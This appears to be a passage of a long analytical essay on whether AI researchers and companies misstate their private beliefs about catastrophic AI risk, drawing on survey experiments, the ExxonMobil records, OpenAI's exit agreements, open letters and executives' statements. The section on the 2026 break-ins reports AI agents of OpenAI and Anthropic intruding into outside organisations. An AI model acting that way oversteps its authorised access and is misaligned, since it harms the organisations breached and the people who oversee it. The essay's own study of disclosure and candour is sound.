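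Students' public answers revealed less than their private ones, but most of the information survived. If a student's private answer let an observer guess his party correctly 80% of the time, a 30% loss of information would reduce that to about 75%, and a 50% loss to about 72%. Braghieri's own prediction tests on the San Diego students found similar drops. Someone shown one Democrat's answers and one other student's answers would pick out the Democrat 82% of the time if both had answered anonymously, and 75% if both had answered publicly. For telling donors to a group that supports transgender athletes from non-donors, the figures were 83% and 73%.

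Two features of the study make the result more credible. Braghieri thought of the mutual information measure only after planning the first wave, which gave him some room to pick one that favored his result, but before the 2023 wave he registered the earlier paper as his analysis plan. The result also doesn't require the anonymous students to have been completely honest, because the comparison would still show that students were less honest with an audience.

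Most of the loss in the first wave came from scrambling rather than pooling, so adjusting every answer equally would not have recovered it.

### How well readers allow for pressure

Braghieri next paid other students to predict the results of the first experiment, and more accurate guesses had a better chance of earning a bonus. In May 2020 he showed them the public answers to each statement and asked them to guess the average private answer. Averaged over the sensitive statements, 74% of them correctly guessed the direction of the difference between public and private answers, and their typical guesses were close to the true averages. But they had help from reading both sets of instructions and seeing the public and private answers to two example statements.

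They were much worse at judging who was misreporting. Forty-six per cent correctly said that moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, but 36% said the opposite. Seventy per cent thought that white students shifted more than others, which the first experiment did not support. More than 60% of the students overestimated how many of these questions they had answered correctly. Because they did not realise how many moderates and conservatives were publicly endorsing liberal positions, nearly all of them overestimated how much such endorsements revealed about a speaker's politics.

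Someone reading AI experts' public statements could make the same mistake. Suppose that academics and company researchers all privately put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, but the academics say 10% in public to avoid sounding foolish. With equal numbers in each group, the public average is 15%. A policymaker might correctly guess that the true average is 20% but assume that the company researchers are the ones understating the risk. She would then conclude that company researchers privately believe 30% and academics 10%, which gives the right average but is wrong for every expert in both groups.

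For the published paper, Braghieri redesigned the prediction experiment and ran it on 656 San Diego students. He showed some students the instructions for the anonymous survey and others those for the public one, then asked how Democrats and other students had answered. If students allow for social pressure without a reminder, the two groups' predictions should differ. Orlando reports that students tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic when nobody drew their attention to social pressure.

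When students had to infer private answers from public ones, however, the later students seem to have erred the other way, by correcting too much. This is implied by a contrast Braghieri draws in the appendix between the two versions of the experiment: the 2020 students did not systematically overestimate how much their peers distorted their answers. He attributes this to the two examples, which the later students did not get.

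So readers may correct too little until something makes them suspicious, and then correct too much. A student who meets a calm sentence about AI risk in a textbook has no particular reason to wonder whether its author was holding back. A journalist who has just read that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous may discount a sincere warning.

### Tweets as evidence of private conduct

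Angeli and Lowe (2022), in *Virtue Signals*, compared what academics tweeted about racial justice with what they did. The academics had chosen to publish these opinions, whereas people might never have volunteered the opinions they give in a questionnaire. The researchers emailed 11,450 academics at American universities in the name of fictitious students who wanted to discuss graduate study, and randomly varied whether the name sounded Black or white.

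Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a white one. Those who had tweeted were 1.9 points more likely to accept the Black student. The overall acceptance rate was about 30%, so the tweets were good evidence of behaviour. This held when the researchers compared academics with similar politics in the same kind of position. In a separate study of 1,704 other Americans, people who agreed to retweet a civil rights organisation gave it 53% more money than those who declined.

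Tweets were worse evidence when the incentive to post was strong. Many academics tweeted about race just after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, when they were under pressure to speak out. Their tweets from those weeks gave no indication of how they treated Black students beyond what their later tweets gave. Original tweets, which bring the poster more credit, added no information beyond retweets. The donation study had a similar result, with a retweet 23% less informative about giving than a private statement of support, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

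These comparisons are about prediction and don't establish motives. Angeli and Lowe note that tweets could be informative even if everyone who posted them wanted only to look good. An expert's sincerity is therefore a separate question from whether her statement is useful evidence. If AI researchers behave similarly, a remark in a little-read technical discussion should be better evidence of what a researcher believes than a post in a week when all her colleagues are posting.

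Private answers can also mislead. Pager and Quillian (2005) found that the attitudes 156 employers reported toward hiring former offenders did not predict whom they hired. Angeli and Lowe contrast this work with their own.

Angeli and Lowe also asked 1,752 graduate students to predict how academics who tweet about racial justice, and those who don't, treat Black students. The average guess was fairly accurate, but about half of the students were too cynical and thought the tweets revealed almost nothing. Such readers would ignore useful information. But their cynicism also gives people less reason to post insincerely, because cynics admire them less for posting.

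### What scientists pay for voicing opinions

Braghieri's students guarded against disapproval they imagined. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, measured how much disapproval scientists actually face when they express political views. They asked 3,700 Americans, in an initial sample and a replication, to rate invented academics whose profiles included political messages based on real tweets.

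In the initial sample of 1,700, respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible. They rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible and strongly Democratic ones 11% less credible. For moderate Republicans and Democrats, the reductions were 9% and 7% respectively. Respondents were also less willing to read what non-neutral scientists wrote. Much of this pattern reflected respondents' own political loyalties. Democrats trusted Democratic scientists about as much as neutral ones, and Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican scientists.

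The researchers also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries. Journalists matter more to the public record because they decide which experts other people hear. Those surveyed rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists the reductions were 5% and 2%, neither clearly different from zero. The sample leaned liberal, and conservative journalists showed a comparable bias against Democrats. If journalists filter experts this way, their readers may hear a skewed selection of views even when every expert speaks frankly.

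The same researchers surveyed 128 scientists, many of whom said they hesitated to share political views on social media. The scientists expected to lose more credibility than the experiment had found. Scientists who overestimate this loss will stay silent more often than the real loss would justify. Those surveyed expected that, on balance, sharing opinions within their own field would slightly help their reputation and sharing opinions outside it would slightly harm it.

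An AI researcher who warns about catastrophe is usually speaking within her field, and her warning need not mark her as a Democrat or a Republican. The penalties above may therefore be a poor guide to what she would face. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), whom Alabrese and colleagues cite, studied a closer parallel. They found that advocacy by climate scientists barely affected their credibility, except when they supported nuclear power. This suggests that audiences may tolerate advocacy in general but punish particular positions. An AI researcher might lose no credibility by requesting more safety research but a good deal by demanding a halt to development. In a further test with economists, though, Alabrese and colleagues found that merely sharing politically charged research lowered credibility among people whose politics it contradicted. If AI risk became a party issue, researchers could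 lose credibility in the same way even if they spoke only about their own field.

### Telling people what others think

If people hide their views because they believe no one else shares them, accurate information about what others think could lead them to speak openly. Morales and Samahita (2025) tested this in *Conformity and Silence*, using two online experiments with a total of 3,152 American adults. They asked participants for their opinions on transgender women in women's sports and on whether people are too sensitive about race, then asked permission to post each answer on Twitter under the participant's name. Participants took the request as real, although the chance of publication was extremely low, as the researchers explained afterwards.

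People who knew when they gave their opinions that these might be published gave more left-leaning ones, in line with the prevailing norm. Political independents accounted for most of the change. Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts had only a weak and statistically insignificant effect on willingness to publish. Learning that a large share of earlier participants had agreed to publish significantly increased willingness, but only among people who had not read about the lost jobs. It did so even though participants did not learn which opinions those earlier participants held.

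The experiments also bear on selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as representative. Morales and Samahita paid participants for accurate guesses about what people thought overall and what the people willing to publish thought. Participants expected overall opinion to be further to the right than published opinion, so they evidently understood that the people who speak up are not a random sample. They therefore did not neglect selection completely, although the question itself may have prompted them to think about who stays silent.

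Learning what others privately think can change what people are willing to do as well as what they say. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. According to Braghieri, telling a random group of the men how many of their peers actually supported it made the married ones more willing to let their wives take jobs. Braghieri also describes a shift in the opposite political direction in the United States, where Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin found that Donald Trump's rise and victory in 2016 made people more willing to express hostility to immigrants in public, probably because they learned how many others shared it.

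In both cases people learned what others thought, not whether they were right. Disclosing AI researchers' private views would be more complicated, because those views are also evidence about the danger. A policymaker who learned that most researchers were more worried than they had admitted would have reason to raise her own estimate of the risk. A researcher who learned the same thing might become more willing to speak even if her own views stayed the same.

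### From students to AI experts

None of the experiments described here studied AI experts or asked about AI risk, so they cannot establish whether researchers misstate how dangerous they think AI is. They do suggest what to expect if researchers respond to an audience as other people do.

Most of Braghieri's statements were about what ought to happen, so the experiment mainly tested whether students falsify their preferences, for example by insincerely endorsing reparations. An expert who publicly states half the risk she believes in is falsifying her knowledge. Only one of the eight statements used in all three waves, that racial microaggressions are an important problem on campus, was mainly about how things are. It produced the largest shift, a third of a point. This hints that pressure also affects factual judgements, but it is only one statement, and what counts as "important" depends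 partly on a person's values.

The direction of the pressure is harder to establish for AI researchers than for the students at Santa Barbara, who broadly agreed about which opinions were acceptable there. An AI researcher has several audiences, which may reward different answers. To repeat Braghieri's experiment on AI researchers, one would first have to ask them which answer is safer to give to each audience. If their replies conflicted, one could not expect the record to lean in a single direction.

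As a rough calculation, suppose that researchers' private estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 15%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations towards calm would lower the public average to a little over 12%, and a shift of 0.24 would lower it to about 10%. Either change is small compared with the disagreement among experts. Pressure as mild as that in Braghieri's study could not make a field of privately alarmed researchers look complacent.

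Experts may face much stronger pressure than the students did, since a researcher can lose a job or a grant, while the students risked only strangers thinking badly of them. The pressure may also be weaker, because professional pride in accuracy makes it more uncomfortable to say something false, though this effect is probably smaller for forecasts that nobody can check.

Which people change their answers may matter more than the average change. In the student experiments, the people furthest from the local norm changed their answers most, so public opinion looked more uniform than private opinion. If the same holds for AI, the least worried people at a safety-minded laboratory and the most worried people in a sceptical university department would change their stated views most, making each institution look more united than it is. The two distortions might cancel in a national average, but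 a journalist who called one person at each place would overestimate how far the institutions differ.

A direct test would repeat the student experiment with AI researchers, but it would need many participants. Braghieri's combined analysis plan, *Political Correctness Part 1* (2023), calculates that 1,000 students would give him an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.13 standard deviations. A trial with 100 researchers from one laboratory could easily miss the effect even if they shifted their answers as much as the students did. Participants in so small a group might also doubt that their answers would stay anonymous, because a few details about someone's job could identify them.

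## Company records: contracts, internal documents and public statements

Company records can reveal a gap between private and public knowledge even if no one agrees to take part in a study. Employees write memos for their own purposes, and some become public years later. The best-known comparison of internal documents with public statements is about climate change.

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their merger. The documents ranged from internal memos to advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion columns) that the companies had run in The New York Times. ExxonMobil had republished some of the memos and challenged its critics to read them all.

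For each document, the researchers recorded whether its writers accepted that humans are warming the planet, doubted it, did some of both, or took no position. One researcher coded every document. Both independently coded a random 36 and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. Because doubt had once been reasonable, they excused doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about its human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, first reached each conclusion.

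| Kind of document | Dates | Number | Number taking a position | Share of those accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

The allowance for reasonable doubt makes a large difference to the results for the internal papers. Without it, only 3 of the 18 express outright acceptance of human-caused warming, and 11 mix acceptance with doubt. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon staff estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C, but added that nobody yet had unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Even so, 14 of the 18 papers contain at least partial acceptance of the human cause, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials.

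Nearly all the internal papers are from before 1990 and most of the advertorials came later, so the table does not compare what the companies knew with what they said at the same time. Mobil's own record allows a closer comparison. In 1995 it helped write an industry primer that rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. In 1997 it told readers of The New York Times, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". The evidence of a discrepancy is weaker on whether warming would be serious. The advertorials expressed more doubt about this than the peer-reviewed papers, but the differences between the four kinds of document could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

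ExxonMobil disputed the study. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports that a company vice-president, Vijay Swarup, alleged "at least two methodological flaws". He objected that the researchers had examined few of the advertorials and had treated two separate companies as one. Supran and Oreskes responded in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They added that, in a larger set of 1,448 advertisements, they found that both companies had misled the public before and after the merger.

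Another critic, Kimberly Neuendorf, complained that the people coding the documents knew what the study was meant to find, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. ExxonMobil paid for her critique, but that does not make her objection wrong. Supran and Oreskes (2021) partly answered it in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, which used software to compare the wording of 180 documents. They again found that the company had stressed some topics in public and avoided others. Using software kept coders' expectations from affecting the word counts, though such counts cannot show whether a sentence is misleading.

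The company's scientists reported human-caused warming in journals that anyone could read, so the widest gap was between what specialists and newspaper readers learned from the company. The scientists did not necessarily write the advertisements, so it may be that no one wrote anything they disbelieved. Knowledge falsification is something individuals do, and the count is not evidence that any particular person did it. Newspaper readers would have been misled in the same way whether one person or two wrote the two accounts.

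A researcher who wanted to repeat the exercise for AI companies would have little to count, because few of their internal documents about catastrophic risk have become public. She could still measure a gap between internal and public statements, but she could not say which were nearer the truth, because AI risk has no equivalent of 1990 and 1995, the dates after which doubt about climate change stopped being reasonable. For now, outsiders have to rely on contracts, open letters, leaks and court exhibits.

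### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed broke it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Hasnain quotes a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* notes that this equity could be worth millions of dollars.

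OpenAI withdrew the terms within days. On 23 May it told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, and it released them from the non-disparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception covers people whom the company had also promised not to disparage, so some of them may still be bound.

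These terms are evidence of secrecy, because they required silence but did not require anyone to claim that OpenAI was safe. The ban on mentioning the agreement still made the silence more misleading than an ordinary confidentiality clause would, because outsiders did not know that the silence was required. Many of the people best placed to judge the company's safety work were leaving at the time. Fortune (2024) reports that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August, all within a few months.

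It is harder to say how much criticism the terms prevented. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, left that May with little explanation. IT Brew (2024) repeated Vox's suggestion that the exit paperwork might be why they said so little. But soon afterwards, before OpenAI had released anyone from the clause, Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

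The affair also produced a statement that may be false, though it was not about AI risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of the equity provision that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then obtained company papers with his signature. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) describes incorporation documents from April 2023 that gave the company powers over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely, so the signature proves that Altman could have known about the provision, but not that he did, which falsification would require.

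### "A Right to Warn" and the law

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They listed risks up to human extinction and wrote that AI companies have substantial non-public information about the dangers of their systems but little obligation to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism, set up an anonymous channel for concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

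Seven of the signers gave their names and six did not. All four who then worked at OpenAI were anonymous, compared with two of the seven who had left. If still working there had no bearing on anonymity, the chance that all four would be among the six anonymous signers would be about 4.5%. The group is small and self-selected, but this is the pattern one would expect if current employees had more to lose. Neel Nanda, the only signer then employed at Google DeepMind, gave his name.

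The Decoder notes that OpenAI had an anonymous hotline by then and a new safety committee, although Altman sat on the committee. The letter's signers described a general problem but identified no hidden finding or false public statement, a gap Platformer raised in the title of its article, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The letter is good evidence that some employees kept quiet or spoke only anonymously, but it does not show that the companies falsified anything.

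The signers also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. It does not protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. The AI Whistleblower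 Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers nationwide.

Laws of this kind are better suited to protecting evidence than opinions. An engineer who saw a model evade its safety controls can report a specific danger, but a colleague who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone has nothing specific to report. That sort of judgement is also the easiest to misstate slightly.

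### Research that companies hold back

Companies can also mislead outsiders by choosing which true findings to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals.

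DeepMind reportedly withheld research for competitive reasons, which would make this ordinary commercial secrecy. But some of that research would have been unwelcome, as well as useful to rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If the scientists' account is right, withholding it made the published record too favorable to both companies.

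If a laboratory runs ten studies of its models and four find a problem, an outsider who sees all ten learns that 40% found one. If the laboratory withholds three of those four, she sees seven studies, only one of which (14%) found a problem, even though every published paper is accurate and every author is sincere. She can correct for the omission only if she knows how many studies were never published, and selection neglect would make her unlikely to ask.

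WIRED reported in 2025 that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing unfavourable economic findings, such as evidence that AI might eliminate jobs. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope.

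Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds two details that make the accusation more plausible. The team's head reported to the company's chief of global affairs, who is known for managing political damage, and the team had recently publicised a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, had earlier given its publishing constraints as a reason for leaving, explaining that so many people scrutinised OpenAI's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. That would discourage controversial work, whether alarming or reassuring. If the economists' accounts are accurate, they describe secrecy and selective emphasis in research on jobs. They are some evidence of how a company treats bad news, but no direct evidence of what its researchers think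 about extinction.

Missing safety reports are easier for outsiders to notice. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's testing and limits. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the report was forthcoming, but Fortune (2025) found that it was still missing a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research system weeks late. These delays may also reflect secrecy, or the companies may only have been slow.

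### What Altman said, and to whom

Altman has spoken about extinction for more than a decade, so his statements are easier to compare over time than any other executive's. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said publicly that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.

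On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal read the blog sentence back to him, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not about employment and that Altman had not yet said what it was. Altman answered, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

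His testimony is better described as selective emphasis than as concealment. He chose the milder topic when a senator offered it to him, and a senator who relied on the hearing alone would have had a vaguer idea of his fears than a reader of his blog. But two weeks later he publicly signed the statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which someone trying to conceal that belief would not have done.

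His tone then became more optimistic. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," according to a collection of technology executives' statements that a freelance journalist compiled in late 2024 for the Obsolete Newsletter. In September 2024 he published an essay about the coming age of intelligence in which the only specific downside he mentioned was disruption to the labour market.

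These statements are mostly consistent. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could call AI the greatest threat to humanity and also say that he doesn't expect everyone to die. The remark from June 2015 is the exception, because "most likely" means more than even odds, unless he was joking, as the line about great companies suggests. The clearest change was in how often he raised the subject. He may have become less worried as he watched real systems develop, or he may have found the worry inconvenient once he had investors and regulators to think about. His public statements alone are not enough to tell whether he changed his mind or falsified his views.

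A few private documents have come out through Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accuses the company he helped to found of betraying its charitable mission. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost certainly no. He suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. His private and public statements in 2015 were therefore broadly in line, which counts against the idea that he invented the danger for the public. But the email is weaker evidence than it seems, because Altman was writing to a potential backer who was already known for his fear of AI. Musk's complaint alleges that Altman preyed on that fear.

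Another email from the case comes closer to showing a gap between public statements and private views. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He was partly concerned about safety, since publishing everything could help an unscrupulous developer build a dangerous system. In the same email, to which Musk replied "Yup", he said openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

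The founders therefore privately expected OpenAI to become less open, while its name and launch announcement advertised openness. If they let recruits believe otherwise, that was preference falsification, and it also hid the view of the danger behind the preference. But Sutskever was responding to an essay published after the launch, so he may have held a different view when OpenAI made the announcement. He also still believed that openness was right for the time being, and OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself. The exchange is the best candidate for falsification among these records, but it is debatable. No comparable private document dates from 2023 or 2024, when Altman's public tone changed.

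### The break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows a different check, which is to compare when a company learned something alarming with when it told the public. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day, along with the agents' intrusion into another company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

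The one-day delay shows only that there was little concealment. The victim had already gone public, so OpenAI could expect somebody to trace the attack to the company eventually. Its promptness is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat an incident that no outsider had noticed.

Anthropic's disclosure is harder to interpret. On 30 July the company announced that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The date of the announcement doesn't show when staff learned of the break-ins. The company kept them secret for months if staff recognised them when they happened, but it may have disclosed them almost at once if staff found them only by reviewing old tests.

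Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said in a podcast interview that developers might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt, Axios reports. He named a new event and explained how it affected him, as someone who had sincerely changed his mind would. The pause was also a sacrifice for his company, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than the interview, although a company worried about lawsuits would have had other reasons to pause.

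### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, 28 July, all from companies building frontier models.

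Employees could sign anonymously. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones (24% of the total). Of all the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The named signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, and Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, had also signed by name.

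No current OpenAI employee signed "A Right to Warn" by name in 2024, but dozens signed the new statement by name two years later. Signing the 2026 statement carried much less risk, so the change does not show that employees were no longer afraid. The 2024 letter criticised the signers' own employers, whereas the 2026 statement was also signed by OpenAI's chief scientist and asked for something the company endorsed. OpenAI said the world might one day need to "pace the rate of AI advancement", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

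Another letter from 2026 was on a subject more dangerous for its signers, and Engadget reports that only about half of them gave their names. More than 450 employees of Google and OpenAI signed it to support Anthropic in its dispute with the US defence secretary over military uses of AI. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies through fear, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That is close to Kuran's explanation of why people who share a hidden view fail to act on it.

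A quarter of the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed anonymous, so some employees preferred not to attach their names even to a mild request that their employers tolerated. They may have worried about future employers or online abuse, or simply disliked publicity. They didn't falsify anything, because the published total includes their support. The total doesn't measure how many employees fear extinction. A signer could want the government to be able to slow AI development because of cyberattacks, or as insurance against a danger he thinks remote, and many employees who didn't sign may be worried too.

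### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Critics have drawn opposite conclusions from company records. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. LeCun also accuses the companies of regulatory capture. Hinton replied on social media that his departure from Google did not fit such a conspiracy.

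Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that talk of extinction distracts politicians from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and so delays rules that would cost companies money now. He notes that American and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

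Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. Their opposition counts against Ng's version, because companies trying to burden their rivals with regulation should have welcomed the bill, but it fits Kayser-Bril's view that the companies want no binding rules at all.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence of insincerity is that several executives, including Musk, called in March 2023 for a moratorium on powerful new models and then none of them observed it. But a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, because competitors would overtake him. Kayser-Bril cites no internal documents. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story about AI risk worked than secretly agreed on it.

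The Obsolete Newsletter answers the charge that warnings about AI are marketing by looking at who gives them. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Elon Musk was the only current head of a large technology firm who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear of extinction were good for business, more of these executives would probably spread it.

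One weakness of the argument is that Nvidia and Apple don't need such a story to sell their products, but a young laboratory raising its first billion dollars might. A commenter on the article made roughly this case against Altman, saying that he talked up the danger while OpenAI needed money and safety-minded recruits, then stopped once safety became an obstacle to profit. The journalist agreed that something like this may have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. An AI company employee had told the journalist that the founders' concern was usually genuine, based on conversations "in very private settings". This testimony directly concerns private beliefs, but it is anonymous and secondhand.

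The same article contains the best material for the opposite charge, that companies play down the danger. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This gives a motive for pressing others to keep quiet, but it does not show Zuckerberg falsifying anything, since he has also dismissed the danger in public. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks that AI could kill everyone and regards such machines as the next step in evolution. If the reports are right, he has stayed largely silent in public about a startling belief, which is not the same as making a false statement.

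Amodei's case is better documented. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about how well AI could turn out, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". He adjusted his emphasis for his audience, but he did so openly and kept warning about the risks, so readers could take the adjustment into account.

The charge that executives played down the risks also fits poorly with what they said in 2026. If they fell silent as the commercial stakes grew, they should have been quietest that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic were earning far more than in 2024. Instead, Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" and Altman talked about slowing down. A defender of the charge could answer that silence would have looked worse than concern after the break-ins. Those who suspect marketing could say that a model capable of breaking into other companies is an impressive product. The warnings are weak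 evidence for either side, since both can explain them after the fact. A private message in which an executive dismissed a danger he was warning about in public, or admitted one he was denying, would be much stronger evidence, but neither side has produced one.

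## First-hand accounts of what researchers and advocates hold back

Researchers and campaigners have described what they and their colleagues leave out when they talk to outsiders, although no leaked message has settled whether AI executives misstate their fears. Much of this testimony comes from arguments among the researchers and campaigners themselves. In October 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused a large part of their field of lying to the public.

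In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) attacked a line of reasoning they said they had heard too often. People who reason this way think it would be great if companies stopped working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, but consider a stop infeasible. They expect that if they asked for one, they would look extreme and lose influence over smaller measures. So they ask for the smaller measures and keep quiet about the stop, while taking care never to say anything strictly false.

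In 2023 one of those smaller measures was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards fall behind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour made their full charge in the copy they posted on the effective altruism movement's forum. That movement has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. They wrote that many supporters of these policies privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on meant a greater than 10% chance that everyone would die. Because those supporters publicised the policies and not the belief, outsiders kept telling Leahy and Alfour that the two of them held a minority view.

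Their complaint contains all three links of Kuran's argument but offers little evidence for the first, the gap between private and public belief. They quoted no private conversation, and they singled out Christiano for his silence.

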